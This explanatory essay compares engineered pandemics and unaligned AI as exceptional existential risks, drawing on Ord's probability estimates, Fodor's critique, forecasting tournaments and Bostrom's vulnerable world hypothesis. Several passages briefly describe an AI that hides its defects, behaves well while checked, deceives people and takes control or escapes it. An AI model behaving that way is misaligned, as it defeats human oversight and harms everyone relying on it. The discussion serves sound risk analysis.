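# Why engineered pandemics are grouped with AI as a second exceptional risk

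## What does it mean to treat AI and engineered pandemics as exceptions?

Writers on the survival of humanity often discuss engineered pandemics and unaligned artificial intelligence together. An engineered pandemic is a worldwide outbreak of a pathogen that people have altered, designed or rebuilt, whether they release it on purpose or by accident. Unaligned AI is an AI system that pursues goals its makers did not intend and would not endorse. The two have little science in common, but a view about technology in general links them. People who hold this view think new technology does far more good than harm and that people can usually correct the harm once they see it, so they oppose most attempts to slow invention. They make an exception for advanced AI, and some make a second for the engineering of pathogens.

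The philosophers Toby Ord and Nick Bostrom gave the pairing of AI and engineered pandemics much of its standing. Ord estimates that these are the two greatest threats to humanity this century. Bostrom's vulnerable world hypothesis holds that some level of technology will very probably devastate civilisation unless policing and global governance become far stronger.

The harm from AI or an engineered pandemic could vary in severity. An existential catastrophe is human extinction, or a collapse or loss of control from which humanity's prospects never recover. A global catastrophe kills a large share of humanity but may leave recovery possible, and each study sets its own threshold. *Preventing catastrophic pandemics*, by the careers organisation 80,000 Hours, cites a forecasting tournament that set the threshold for a catastrophe at the death of 10% of humanity and asked separately about an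 engineered pathogen killing more than 1%. The Black Death killed about 10% of the people then alive, which would just meet the higher threshold, and civilisation survived. Some societies have recovered from pandemics that killed half their members. 80,000 Hours therefore accepts that there is "reasonable debate" over whether even an engineered pandemic could end humanity, though it thinks one might.

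### Who makes the exceptions

First-hand statements that name only these two technologies are rare. Sam Altman came close in 2015, some months before he co-founded OpenAI. In a blog post, *Machine intelligence, part 1*, he called superhuman machine intelligence "probably the greatest threat to the continued existence of humanity". He gave an engineered virus as an example of a threat that was "more certain to happen" but unlikely to kill everyone.

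Michael Nielsen, a scientist who worked on AI and came to doubt whether he should have, also names both risks in *How to be a wise optimist about science and technology?* (2024). Most of the essay concerns artificial superintelligence, a system that far outperforms an intelligent human at nearly all intellectual tasks, and he describes biological risk as "the risk many see as most imminent". But his list of possible routes to catastrophe also includes self-replicating nanobots, easily built nuclear weapons and the large-scale compromise of computer systems. He suspects that science and technology as a whole may be the threat, so he questions the rule itself more than he treats AI and engineered pandemics as exceptions to it.

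Statements that single out AI are much easier to find. On the website of their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares answer no to the question *Are you anti-technology?* They champion nuclear energy, cryonics and medical trials that deliberately infect volunteers, and they would even applaud London's decision to industrialise on coal despite the lung cancer it caused. They make an exception for superintelligent AI because of the scope of the risk. They argue that a person may gamble with his own life, and perhaps with his customers' lives if they understand the danger, but that gambling with the whole species is different. That reason would also apply to a sufficiently lethal pathogen. Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic and former technology journalist, describes a similar shift from fascination to fear, which he says he made "reluctantly" (Clark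 (2025), in *Technological Optimism and Appropriate Fear*).

Vitalik Buterin, who co-founded the Ethereum blockchain, wrote the essay "My techno-optimism" in response to a manifesto of nearly the same name by the venture capitalist Marc Andreessen (Fortune, 2023). Buterin worries about artificial plagues and wants money spent on defences against them, but like Altman he considers them a lesser risk than AI, and he uses the word "fundamentally" only for AI. He thinks even an artificial pandemic would leave islands of civilisation that could rebuild, while a hostile superintelligence might leave no survivors.

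### Trial and error as the defence of technology

The usual argument for letting inventors work freely holds even when some inventions are unsafe, as long as mistakes are survivable and people learn from them. For example, doctors linked thalidomide, a drug that pregnant women took for morning sickness, to birth defects within a few years of its launch. The makers withdrew it, and governments tightened the testing of medicines. These changes came too late for thousands of children but protected those born later.

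Caution can also harm people. The computer scientist Scott Aaronson gives the example of campaigners against nuclear power, who felt sure they were saving the world but kept countries burning fossil fuels by driving up the cost of reactors. The psychiatrist and blogger Scott Alexander quotes this argument in "Kelly Bets On Civilization", a post on Astral Codex Ten, and agrees with it about nuclear power. He then uses a problem from the theory of gambling to argue that the same reasoning fails for AI.

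Suppose a gambler has $1,000 and may bet any part of it once a day, double or nothing, with a 75% chance of winning. Each dollar staked brings back $1.50 on average. The gambler who stakes everything every day therefore has the highest average wealth, about $7,600 after five days. But that average comes from one lucky outcome. The chance of having lost everything by then is 1 − 0.75⁵, or 76%. The Kelly rule recommends staking the fraction *f* that makes wealth grow fastest over a long run of bets, which means maximising

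0.75 log(1 + *f*) + 0.25 log(1 − *f*).

The answer here is *f* = 0.5. As *f* approaches 1, the second term falls without limit, because a gambler with nothing left cannot bet again.

Alexander thinks science and technology are excellent bets, and that society should make nearly all of them as long as each one risks much less than everything. If society bet on ten technologies like nuclear power, each with a 50% chance of turning out well, some people would die and everyone else would be rich. With ten technologies like AI at the same odds, a single bad outcome would kill everyone, so the chance that anyone survived would be 1 in 1,024.

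The even odds are only for illustration, and the argument depends heavily on the actual odds. Alexander concedes that the first vaccination carried some minute chance of producing a pathogen that killed everyone. A rule against ever staking everything would therefore have forbidden vaccination. The rule needs a probability below which a risk of ruin is acceptable, and he does not give one. He also admits that a world which never tried to build AI would be "pretty depressing". His treatment of pathogens is uneven. He says anyone would shut down a laboratory for superviruses, whatever the general record of progress. But he also lists gain-of-function research on coronaviruses (experiments that give a virus new or stronger properties) with leaded petrol, as a big loss from which society has mostly recovered. This assumes that such research caused Covid-19, which is still disputed. Even if it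 did, the example belongs with the technologies that trial and error can handle.

Technology's general record supports Andreessen and others who admit no exceptions, but it doesn't establish that any particular technology is good. In his newsletter Slow Boring, Matthew Yglesias uses the name "the Techno-Optimist's Fallacy" for the inference that each new technology is good because technology has been good on balance. Cheaper ways of making fentanyl were a kind of progress, but he doubts that any techno-optimist would welcome them. Nor does anyone want tactical nuclear weapons sold to the public. Nearly everybody accepts some limits, but people imposed most of the familiar ones after they had seen the damage. Those who treat AI and pathogens as exceptions are asking for much more, because they want restraint before the damage occurs.

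Treating AI and engineered pandemics as exceptions is justified only if trial and error would fail for them. For trial and error to work, somebody must notice a failure and trace it to its cause. Enough people and institutions must survive to act on the lesson, and they must act faster than the harm grows. They also need something to act on, such as a product they can recall or a chemical they can phase out. Correction fails if any of these conditions is missing, but that alone doesn't justify an exception, because the harm may be limited, as when an unnoticed fault in a toaster burns down one house. The harm must also be on a scale that reaches everyone.

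Four features supposedly produce that combination in both technologies.

- Self-replication is the capacity of a harmful thing to make more of itself without further work by whoever started it; the test is whether the harm keeps growing once its author stops, and what limits it.
- Access cost is the money, equipment and skill that a person needs in order to use a technology, and the claim is that it is falling; the test is what someone with little training and a modest budget can do now that was out of reach ten years ago.
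- Offence dominance is a state of affairs in which causing harm is cheaper or faster than preventing it; the test is who comes out ahead when attacker and defender hold the same tools.
- Irreversibility is the impossibility of undoing an invention, a release or its damage; the test is which of those three a determined government could still reverse.

Many familiar technologies have one of these features. Computer worms copy themselves, for example, and guns are cheap. A feature supports grouping engineered pandemics with AI only to the extent that both have it and most other technologies lack it or have it only mildly.

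### Accident, misuse and loss of control

A catastrophe could begin when people accidentally release something dangerous or when someone deliberately uses it to cause harm. The people in charge could also lose control of a system that acts on its own, even if nobody leaked or misused it.

Pathogens could cause a catastrophe through accident or misuse. A leak from a British laboratory led to the last death from smallpox in 1978, a year after the disease had disappeared from nature. In 2001, someone mailed anthrax spores to American news outlets and two senators, killing five people. Neither event was an engineered pandemic, but each shows how one might start. 80,000 Hours finds too little data to say with confidence which route is more dangerous. Accidents seem more likely, since most people who work in biotechnology want to help, but it guesses that misuse matters more because an attacker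 could seek out a worse pathogen than an accident would release, and could try again. A spreading pathogen is also out of control in a loose sense, but it can't make plans or behave well to pass a test, as an AI might.

All three routes are possible with AI. A company may deploy a faulty system, or a government may use an obedient one against its enemies. Yudkowsky, Soares and Alexander have the third route in mind. In Alexander's version, an AI conceals its defects, works well while people are checking, and does its damage later. Trial and error would fail at the first step, because nobody would notice the failure in time.

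Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor reject this picture in the Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Normal Technology*. They treat accidents, arms races, misuse and misalignment as separate problems. They expect AI to transform society over decades while people and organisations keep control of it, with more and more jobs consisting of that control. If they are right, loss of control becomes less of a concern, leaving accident and misuse, the same two routes to harm that a pathogen has. AI might then not need to be an exception, unless misuse alone could be bad enough to justify one.

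Nielsen thinks the danger depends on how much power a system confers, whether on its user or on itself. He imagines an entirely obedient superintelligence in the hands of Aum Shinrikyo, the Japanese doomsday cult that in the 1980s and 1990s looked for ways to kill nearly all humans. On this view, AI more closely resembles engineered pathogens, since either could give a few people the power of mass killing. Easier access is central to the risk of misuse, because each additional person with the means adds to the danger. It matters much less for loss of control, which could start inside a single rich company.

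### Likeness and cause

A person might group AI with engineered pandemics because the two are alike, in that each has the features that make trial and error fail. That claim would hold even if no biologist ever used an AI system. Another possible reason is that one leads to the other, as smoking leads to lung cancer. On this view, AI gives people uplift, the gain in a person's ability to do a task that comes from using an AI system, and some of them will use it to make pathogens.

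Nielsen distinguishes two risks from superintelligence. It may make it possible sooner for a small group to cause a catastrophe with some other technology, and it may also become a threat in its own right. The first risk links AI causally to biology, while the second is a separate danger that can be compared with a pandemic point by point. Both could occur in one event if an unaligned AI used a pathogen as its weapon.

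Different evidence would count against each reason. Proof that AI could never help anyone make a pathogen would refute the causal reason but not the likeness. If pathogens and AI turned out to differ on all four features, the likeness would be gone, but AI might still make pandemics more likely. It might also make them less likely by speeding up vaccine development and outbreak detection, and the causal link would then be a reason to use more AI in biology.

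The two views also suggest different remedies. Someone who thinks the two risks are alike has reason to want both technologies restrained in advance, each under its own rules. Someone who accepts only the causal link could make an exception for AI alone and treat engineered pandemics as one of its dangers. Nielsen leans somewhat towards the second view. He writes that if superintelligence were not on the horizon, he would probably leave his broader worry about science and technology to future generations.

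## How likely does Toby Ord think each catastrophe is, and on what grounds?

In *The Precipice* (2020), Toby Ord gave his best guess at the chance that each of eleven dangers would cause an existential catastrophe within the next hundred years. He counts extinction, permanent collapse, and a dystopia that nobody can escape as existential catastrophes.

| Danger | Chance within 100 years |
|---|---|
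| Unaligned AI | 1 in 10 |
| Engineered pandemics | 1 in 30 |
| Unforeseen dangers from human activity | 1 in 30 |
| Other dangers from human activity | 1 in 50 |
| Nuclear war | 1 in 1,000 |
| Climate change | 1 in 1,000 |
| Other environmental damage | 1 in 1,000 |
| Natural pandemics | 1 in 10,000 |
| Supervolcanic eruption | 1 in 10,000 |
| Asteroid or comet impact | 1 in 1,000,000 |
| Stellar explosion | 1 in 1,000,000,000 |
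| Total | 1 in 6 |

Ord's estimates total about 17%. If AI and engineered pandemics are independent, the chance that at least one of them causes an existential catastrophe is 1 − (9/10 × 29/30), or 13%. The other risks add up to between 5% and 6%, nearly all of it from unforeseen dangers and from a mixed group that includes nanotechnology, dystopias and microbes from other planets. The remaining risks, including nuclear war and climate change, add up to about 0.3%. By these estimates, an engineered pandemic is about 33 times as likely as nuclear war to cause an existential catastrophe, and about 330 times as likely as a natural pandemic.

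Ord gives unforeseen dangers the same 1 in 30 as engineered pandemics, so the table doesn't quite single out two technologies. He explained this estimate in an interview, *Toby Ord on the precipice and humanity's potential futures* (Wiblin, Koehler and Harris, 2020). Scientists discovered many of the dangers on the list only recently, and people living fifty or a hundred years ago would have struggled to predict what now look like the greatest ones.

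### What the numbers mean

Ord reports measured rates where scientists have them, such as for large asteroids, but the figures in the table are his own judgments. He told Wiblin and colleagues that readers would not have to accept his numbers after reading his discussion of each risk. But he felt it would be almost irresponsible to call a risk "serious" for a whole book without saying whether he meant one in a million or something much higher. He also dates a catastrophe from the point of no return, so warming that became unstoppable this century would count as a catastrophe of this century even if it destroyed civilisation several centuries later.

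Ord's 1 in 6 estimate takes into account people's efforts to reduce the danger. If people kept mostly ignoring these risks while technology grew more powerful, he would put the total at about 1 in 3. He compares this to Russian roulette with two bullets in the gun, one of which humanity will probably take out. He is optimistic partly because he expects near misses with AI and biotechnology to alarm people into acting. He therefore thinks trial and error can help somewhat even with these two technologies, as long as the early failures are small enough to survive.

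In the caption to the table, Ord warns that each estimate "could easily be a factor of 3 higher or lower". That would put unaligned AI at 3% to 30% and engineered pandemics at 1% to 10%. These ranges overlap, so it is uncertain which risk is greater. Both ranges still lie well above nuclear war's upper limit of 0.3%.

The researcher Michael Aird thought even this claimed too much precision. In *Some thoughts on Toby Ord’s existential risk estimates*, he argued that someone could study existential risk for years and still be unsure of the order of magnitude. A reader replied that the factor of 3 reflects rounding, since rounding to the nearest power of ten can change an estimate by a factor of at most √10, or about 3.2. That would explain the 1 in 1,000 for nuclear war, but not the 1 in 30 for engineered pandemics, which is almost exactly halfway between 1 in 10 and 1 in 100 on a logarithmic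 scale.

### What 2,000 centuries of survival can show

Ord's low figures for natural dangers rest on an argument from humanity's age. *Homo sapiens* has existed for about 2,000 centuries. If natural causes had a chance *r* of ending the species in each century, the chance of lasting this long would be

(1 − *r*)²⁰⁰⁰.

If the natural extinction risk per century, *r*, were 1%, the chance of humans surviving this long would be about 2 in a billion. The chance is 37% if *r* is 1 in 2,000, and 82% if *r* is 1 in 10,000. Ord concludes that the total natural risk is probably below 1 in 2,000 per century. This isn't a strict limit, because at three times that risk, humans would still have had a 1 in 20 chance of surviving this long. The argument also covers natural dangers that nobody has discovered yet, since humanity has survived those too.

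One objection is that only survivors can look back at their record. If a thousand inhabited planets faced a high risk, the people on the few that survived would all conclude that they were safe. Ord answers that the length of the record is still evidence, because in a very dangerous universe nearly everyone who asked the question would be asking it much earlier in their species' history. Koehler, one of the interviewers, points out that a species needs time to become clever enough to ask. Ord grants that this complicates the argument, and that some theories of how to reason from one's own existence would cause problems for parts of his book.

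The bound applies only to dangers that have been present all along and have not grown. Cities and writing go back about 50 centuries, which by the same reasoning supports only a limit of about 2% per century on the risk of civilisation collapsing. Industrial society has lasted about two centuries, which gives a limit of 50%. Genetic engineering is about half a century old, so its record rules out almost nothing. Ord adds that the lack of a reassuring record doesn't show that a risk is high.

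The argument doesn't fully apply to natural pandemics, because people have changed the conditions in which diseases spread. Travel carries infections around the world faster than before, but medicine has improved and humans live in far more places than they did for most of their history. Ord can't say how these changes balance out, and he leaves his estimate of the risk at about 1 in 10,000.

For nuclear war and climate change, Ord relies on what scientists know about the likely damage. He puts the chance of a full-scale nuclear war this century at 5%, and the chance that such a war would end humanity's prospects at 2%, which gives 1 in 1,000. Smoke from burning cities would cool the planet, an effect called nuclear winter. The researchers now working on it don't expect it to kill everyone, and Ord finds it hard to see why a country like New Zealand would collapse. He looked at climate models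 with up to 20 degrees of warming and still found large habitable areas. His 1 in 1,000 for climate change is mainly an allowance for harms that nobody has thought of. He notes that nuclear weapons had existed for almost four decades before anyone proposed nuclear winter.

### Why 1 in 30 for engineered pandemics

Ord thinks engineered pandemics pose a far greater risk than natural ones mainly because people can intend to kill. Evolution favours pathogens that spread, and it favours killing the host only when that helps them spread. Ord thinks accidents with gain-of-function research add little to the risk of extinction, since the altered strains are only somewhat worse than the wild ones. Military programmes try to make diseases much worse and have far more money, although, as Koehler observed, a state presumably wants to spare its own people. A cult that wanted to kill everyone would have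 the fewest resources, but Ord guesses that such groups account for more of the century's risk than states do, because biotechnology is becoming available to many more people.

Ord takes little comfort from the Biological Weapons Convention, which bans these weapons. When he wrote, it had four employees and a smaller budget than an average McDonald's restaurant. The Soviet Union continued its weapons programme for years after signing it.

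These are reasons to rank engineered pandemics far above natural ones, but they don't explain why the risk should be 1 in 30 instead of, say, 1 in 300. Although Ord breaks his nuclear figure into two probabilities that a critic can dispute separately, he offers no such breakdown for engineered pandemics in the interview. The figure is hard to assess partly because, he said, he had held back "quite a lot" of what he thought most dangerous, to avoid giving anyone ideas. The best evidence for it may therefore be unpublishable, yet he accepted that people shouldn't simply trust those who claim to have heard frightening things.

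### Why 1 in 10 for unaligned AI

Ord puts the chance that people create something more intelligent than humanity this century at about 50%, and the chance that humans would then lose control of their future at 20%. Together, these give a 1 in 10 chance of losing control this way. Someone who kept Ord's 20% but now considered such a system almost certain this century would get about 1 in 5.

The 50% matches what Ord took to be the typical view of the public and of AI researchers in surveys. The 20% comes from an analogy with orangutans. Humans, rather than orangutans, control the future of life on Earth because humans are more intelligent and better at working together. A more intelligent system would take away that advantage. The people trying to make such a system share human values were finding the work extremely difficult, so Ord saw no grounds for putting their chance of success above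 80%.

Koehler objected that 20% is a strong claim, because it means people would cause a disaster that hardly anyone wanted. One might expect them to stop if the danger were that clear. Ord replied that states built nuclear arsenals despite the danger, and partly because of it. He also expects the evidence about AI to remain uncertain, so that some developers will think the risk is 50% and others 2%, and those with the lowest estimates will go ahead.

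When there is little evidence, many scientists would start with a probability near zero and ask for proof before raising it. Ord thinks this habit may help scientific debate but is a poor way to form beliefs. He sees no reason to start out nearly certain that humans will stay in charge. Koehler worried that this approach would make people most afraid of whatever they understood least. Ord agreed that ignorance alone isn't enough to justify concern. He would be much less concerned without the analogy to human intelligence and the argument that an AI system pursuing a goal has reasons to deceive people and take control from them.

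He also told Wiblin and colleagues that someone who put the risk from AI at 2% would not be very far from his own view, because a little evidence could shift either of them by a factor of five. But at 2%, AI would fall below engineered pandemics in his table.

Ord's 1 in 10 figure for AI also measures a different kind of harm from his figure for engineered pandemics. He does not claim that AI would cause extinction, because a system that took control might keep people alive for its own purposes. The figure therefore includes futures in which billions of people survive without any say in what happens. His arguments about engineered pandemics are mostly about everyone being killed.

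In *Some thoughts on Toby Ord’s existential risk estimates*, Aird was also unsure whether "unaligned AI" covered only systems that seize power, or also obedient systems that make terrible mistakes or serve a malicious owner. Ord focuses on systems that seize power, but elsewhere in the chapter he mentions deliberate misuse and a gradual slide into a future that AI systems control. If his 1 in 10 leaves out misuse, the table understates the total risk from AI. The comparison with pandemics would also be uneven, since Ord expects the worst pandemics to come from people who mean to cause harm.

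### What Ord changed later

In *The Precipice Revisited*, a talk from almost four years after the book came out, Ord reviewed four of the risks but gave no new numbers. He thought the risk from climate change had fallen, because emissions were well below the worst path and scientists had become more confident that extreme warming was unlikely. He also thought Russia's invasion of Ukraine and the prospect of a new arms race had raised the risk from nuclear war. For pandemics and AI, he saw large changes in both directions and no clear overall trend.

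Covid-19 showed that public health institutions were weak, and governments spent disappointingly little on preparing for the next pandemic. But several vaccines were ready within a year, though experts had expected them to take at least two. Ord was also excited about early detection of new pathogens and cleaner indoor air. But he worried that language models would help more people learn to cause a pandemic.

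Ord's account of gain-of-function research had shifted. In 2020 he told his interviewers that not much of the risk came from it. In the talk, he called it one of the sources of extreme pandemics that had most concerned him in the book. The statements can both be true if he meant extinction in the first and very large pandemics in the second, but a reader would draw different conclusions from each about what lies behind his 1 in 30 estimate.

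He said the leading AI systems had changed in kind since he wrote the book. Back then they were game-playing agents, trained to defeat an opponent without any information about human values. Language models are not agents by nature, and they learn from an enormous amount of human writing, much of it about how people treat one another. The scenario he had focused on in the book therefore did not directly apply to them. But he expected people to build powerful agents out of language models, and developers have since done so, which makes this reassurance weaker. He also thought competition between the largest technology companies had made AI more dangerous.

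### James Fodor's objections

James Fodor responded to Ord in 2020 with a critical review and his own estimates. Aird's (2020) database of published risk estimates lists Fodor's figures as 0.05% for unaligned AI and 0.0002% for engineered pandemics. Ord's estimates are 200 times higher for AI and about 17,000 times higher for pandemics.

Fodor lists five conditions that must hold for an engineered pandemic to cause extinction. A pathogen that could kill everyone must be biologically possible, and the technology to make it must arrive within the century. Somebody must have the ability and the wish to use it. Public health measures must then fail, and so must vaccines and treatments.

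Fodor doubts every condition. If about 7,000 survivors could keep the species going, a pandemic would have to kill more than 99.9999% of humanity. A disease that killed nine in ten people, as the deadliest form of Ebola may do among those it infects, would leave about 800 million alive even if it reached everyone. Fodor adds that changing one property of a pathogen tends to affect others, which makes a combination of extreme properties hard to achieve. He also doubts that a state would want such a weapon. A government can test a nuclear bomb publicly, but it could hardly prove that it had a deadly new pathogen without revealing enough for its enemies to prepare a defence. He criticises Ord for counting the growing number of people who could misuse biology but overlooking the growing number who could use it to fight disease.

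The gap between Fodor's and Ord's estimates seems less strange when it is spread over the five conditions, whose probabilities are multiplied together. Fodor's 0.0002% requires an average probability of about 7% for each condition, while Ord's 1 in 30 requires about 51%. Two people could differ by that much on each condition without either seeming unreasonable.

But multiplying several small probabilities can mislead when the conditions are connected. A group capable of making an extinction-level pathogen would be unusually skilled and might well have considered the defences it would face, so those defences could be much more likely to fail against its pathogen than against ordinary diseases. Fodor's strongest point is the first, that few survivors are needed to avoid extinction, because it doesn't depend on guessing anyone's motives.

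That point matters less if a pandemic could cause a permanent collapse without killing everyone. Ord's figure includes such a collapse, while Fodor's covers only extinction. This difference probably explains only part of the gap, since Ord himself has doubts about permanent collapse. He says civilisation arose independently at least five times, which makes it hard to believe that survivors would never rebuild it. He also notes that, among people who have thought about recovery, some give it a 99.9% chance and others 10%.

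Fodor's estimate for AI covers only one route to catastrophe and leaves out misuse and conflict between powerful systems. He distrusts the surveys behind Ord's 50% because AI researchers expected far too much of their field in the 1950s and 1960s and again in the 1980s. But a poor forecasting record gives no reason to expect every error to run in the same direction. Aird notes that Rohin Shah, an AI safety researcher, criticised some of Fodor's inputs on AI and suggested much higher values, and that Will Bradshaw criticised some of his inputs on pandemics. Fodor warned readers not to take his numbers very seriously and offered them mainly to show how far he disagreed with Ord.

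### Other people's estimates

In 2008, participants at a conference on global catastrophic risks estimated the chance that various dangers would cause human extinction by 2100. Their median answers, which Aird also lists, resemble Ord's.

| Estimate | AI | Engineered pandemics | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2008 conference, median | 5% | 2% | Extinction by 2100 |
| Ord, 2020 | 10% | 3.3% | Existential catastrophe within 100 years |
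| Fodor, 2020 | 0.05% | 0.0002% | Existential catastrophe from AI; extinction from a pandemic; both within 100 years |

All three put AI above engineered pandemics, but the pairing of the two was less settled in 2008 than it later became. The 2008 conference gave weapons based on molecular nanotechnology the same 5% as AI, which also ranked them above engineered pandemics. Twelve years later, Ord placed nanotechnology in a group of miscellaneous dangers with a combined risk of 1 in 50.

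Agreement between such estimates is weak evidence that they are right. Aird warns that many of the people in his database had probably seen one another's figures or discussed them. Some of the figures are also very rough. Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, estimated that failure to align AI reduces the expected value of the future by about 10%, and then called this "kind of a random number".

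People who share Ord's concerns do not always share his numbers. The philosopher Will MacAskill worked with him to start effective altruism, a movement that uses evidence and argument to try to do the most good. MacAskill put the total existential risk this century at about 1%, less than a third of Ord's figure for engineered pandemics alone. He reasons that if humanity might last a million centuries, any one of them is very unlikely to be the most important, so it takes strong evidence to believe that this one is. Ord told Wiblin and colleagues that he and MacAskill differ mainly over this starting assumption. In most of science, enough data would eventually make the starting assumption irrelevant, but there is very little data on a catastrophe that has never happened.

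In the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, specialists and forecasters with experience of predicting other events answered similar questions. 80,000 Hours considers the results perhaps the best available, and gives the range between the two groups' medians for biological risks. The range is 4% to 10% for the chance that a genetically engineered pathogen kills more than 1% of humanity by 2100. It is about 1% to 3% for a biological catastrophe that kills at least 10%, and 1 in 50,000 to 1 in 100 for human extinction.

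The groups' median estimates differ by a factor of about three for a catastrophe and 500 for extinction. The forecasters generally gave lower estimates. If they did so on both questions, their medians imply that roughly one biological catastrophe in 500 would lead to extinction, while the specialists' imply one in three. In that case, the groups disagree mostly about whether a terrible pandemic could kill the last survivors, which is also the point on which Fodor criticizes Ord most strongly. Ord's estimate of 1 in 30 is more than three times the highest of these medians for extinction, although it covers a slightly longer period and includes permanent collapse.

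The tournament's organizers chose specialists who already worked on catastrophic risks. People who think engineered pandemics pose little danger are unlikely to make a career of preventing them, so other biologists might well have given lower figures. But the specialists knew more about the subject, so they may have been right. The forecasters' figures are also open to doubt, because earlier research had tested forecasters on questions that resolved within months or years, and there is little evidence that anyone can predict events several decades ahead.

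80,000 Hours considers an existential catastrophe from AI more likely than one from biology. But it calls the risk from AI more speculative, because pandemics have already killed vast numbers of people, and it acknowledges that some people who have studied both risks find the biological one much more plausible.

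## What does the vulnerable world hypothesis say about each?

Ord estimates how likely each catastrophe is, but his figures don't show how an invention could lead to one. Nick Bostrom addresses this in *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019), though he gives no probability for either risk. He asks what kind of technology the present world could not survive, and how governments would have to change to survive it.

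### The urn of inventions

Bostrom compares invention to drawing balls from an urn without being able to put them back. White balls are beneficial inventions, and grey balls are inventions that do moderate harm or have mixed effects. A black ball would be a technology that by default destroys the civilisation that invents it. Humanity hasn't drawn one yet, which Bostrom attributes to luck rather than careful policy.

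Bostrom's main example is an alternative history of the atomic bomb. In 1933 the physicist Leo Szilard thought of the nuclear chain reaction. A bomb turned out to need several kilograms of plutonium or highly enriched uranium, which are so hard to make that only nine states have nuclear weapons. Bostrom imagines that some glass, a metal object and a battery had been enough. Szilard could persuade other physicists to keep quiet only by telling them why, which would spread the secret. If the government banned nuclear physics, the dismissed physicists would wonder why, and some would work it out. Scientists abroad would make the same discovery. After the first explosions, states could ban glass and seize batteries, but some people would hide theirs, and a few would use them for extortion, out of hatred or just to see what happened. In the version Bostrom calls optimistic, people abandon the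 cities and live without electricity under constant police surveillance.

Bombs turned out to be hard to make, but nobody could have known that before doing the physics. The vulnerable world hypothesis holds that humanity can't count on the same luck every time. If technological development continues, people will at some point gain capabilities that make the devastation of civilisation extremely likely, unless civilisation has moved far enough out of what Bostrom calls the "semi-anarchic default condition". He defines this condition by three features of the present world:

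- States cannot reliably stop individuals or small groups from doing things that more than 99% of people strongly oppose.
- States have no reliable way to solve problems that require them all to cooperate, particularly when their own security is at stake.
- People and governments have many different motives. Many act largely out of self-interest, and a few, the "apocalyptic residual", would destroy civilisation even at great cost to themselves.

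Bostrom defines devastation as anything at least as bad as the death of 15% of the world's population, or a fall of more than 50% in world GDP that lasts over a decade. Today 15% would be about 1.2 billion people. As a share of population, that is more than double the combined death toll of the two world wars and the 1918 influenza pandemic. World GDP fell by perhaps 15% in the Great Depression and mostly recovered within a few years.

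This threshold is much lower than Ord's. Bostrom chose it because he wanted to know what would justify drastic policing or a world government, and he thinks people could reasonably accept either to prevent something well short of extinction. The hypothesis could therefore be true even if Fodor is right that a pandemic would almost certainly leave survivors. For the same reason, evidence for the hypothesis would not support Ord's estimate of 1 in 30.

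### Four types of vulnerability

| Type | How devastation comes about | Bostrom's illustration |
|---|---|---|
| Type-1 | A technology is so destructive and easy to use that the apocalyptic residual very probably devastates civilisation | "Easy nukes" |
| Type-2a | Powerful actors, usually states, have both the means to devastate civilisation and incentives to use them | "Safe first strike", a Cold War in which the side that attacked first could escape retaliation |
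| Type-2b | A great many people have incentives to do slight damage, which adds up to devastation | "Worse global warming", with a rise of 15 or 20 degrees |
| Type-0 | A technology carries a hidden risk, and people who use it in good faith cause devastation by accident | "Surprising strangelets", a physics experiment that turns the planet into strange matter |

Very few people would want to release a doomsday pathogen, so a Type-1 vulnerability depends on how many people could do it. In a Type-2a vulnerability, the danger can come from just two governments acting on ordinary motives, such as fear of a rival.

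An accident can also result from rivalry. In 1942 the physicist Edward Teller worried that a nuclear explosion might ignite the atmosphere. Calculations correctly indicated that it would not. Castle Bravo, a 1954 American hydrogen bomb test, yielded 15 megatons instead of the predicted 6, because scientists had wrongly assumed that one form of lithium would not contribute. A similar mistake about the atmosphere would have ended life on Earth. Bostrom supposes that the wartime scientists had known of a 1% chance of ignition and needed ten more years to rule it out. They might still have tested the bomb, for fear that Germany would get one first. He classes that case as Type-2a, because competition would have driven them to take a risk they knew about.

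### Where pathogens and AI fall

Biotechnology is Bostrom's main real-world example of a possible Type-1 vulnerability. He imagines a weapon that five semi-skilled people could make in a year. If it were a single bulky bomb of a few kilotons, most cities would probably escape. In a scenario he calls "moderately easy bio-doom", the same team makes a biological agent that can kill billions from a single release. Civilisation would then probably fall within a few years, because only one group would have to succeed. The two weapons are equally hard to make, but bombers need a new bomb for every city, while an infection spreads on its own. Bostrom does not try to show that such an agent is possible or that five people could make it.

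Bostrom mentions a race to build superintelligence in an endnote to his discussion of the atmosphere. A leading developer might have to choose between launching its AI before it was safe and losing its lead to a rival willing to take greater risks, so a catastrophe could happen even if none of the competitors wanted one. He calls this a real-world version of the Type-2a vulnerability.

Bostrom's "The Vulnerable World Hypothesis" puts the two risks in different classes that call for different remedies. To prevent an engineered pandemic, governments would have to watch everyone who might be able to make the pathogen. In a race to superintelligence, they would have to restrain the developers and one another, and better surveillance of ordinary citizens would help little. Restricting the most dangerous biology to a few trusted laboratories might reduce the pandemic risk, but if only a few companies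 could develop AI, they would still be racing one another.

Elsewhere in the paper, however, Bostrom lists advances in biological weapons and AI together, along with drone swarms and atomically precise manufacturing, as possible sources of Type-2a vulnerabilities. He is considering use by states there, so the same pathogen could belong to either class, depending on who was likely to use it.

AI could also create a Type-1 vulnerability. *Three Lenses on the AI Revolution* (2025) contrasts nuclear fission, which requires rare materials and complex infrastructure, with AI models, which spread easily once someone releases their weights (the parameters needed to run a copy). If a released model could help almost anyone kill millions, it would resemble easy nukes. *The Loss of Control Playbook* (2025) describes a third possibility, a future "state of vulnerability" in which an AI system has, or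 could get, enough capability and access to escape control. Misalignment or a malfunction could then set off the disaster. In Bostrom's scheme, this would be Type-0 if developers mistakenly believed the system was safe and would have deployed it even without competitors, and Type-2a if they knew the danger but went ahead because of a rival.

### How the risk grows with access

Bostrom's argument about Type-1 vulnerabilities rests on the idea that if enough people can do something terrible, somebody will. A simple formula, which is not in his paper, shows how this works. Suppose *N* people have access to a technology. Each year a fraction *q* of them try to use it for mass destruction, and each attempt has a chance *s* of success. Over *T* years the expected number of successes is *NqsT*. If the attempts are independent, the chance of at least one success is about

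1 − exp(−*NqsT*).

The table illustrates this with invented values: one person in a million makes an attempt each year, one attempt in ten succeeds, and the period is ten years.

| People with access | Expected successes | Chance of at least one |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 0.001 | 0.1% |
| 10,000 | 0.01 | 1% |
| 100,000 | 0.1 | 10% |
| 1,000,000 | 1 | 63% |

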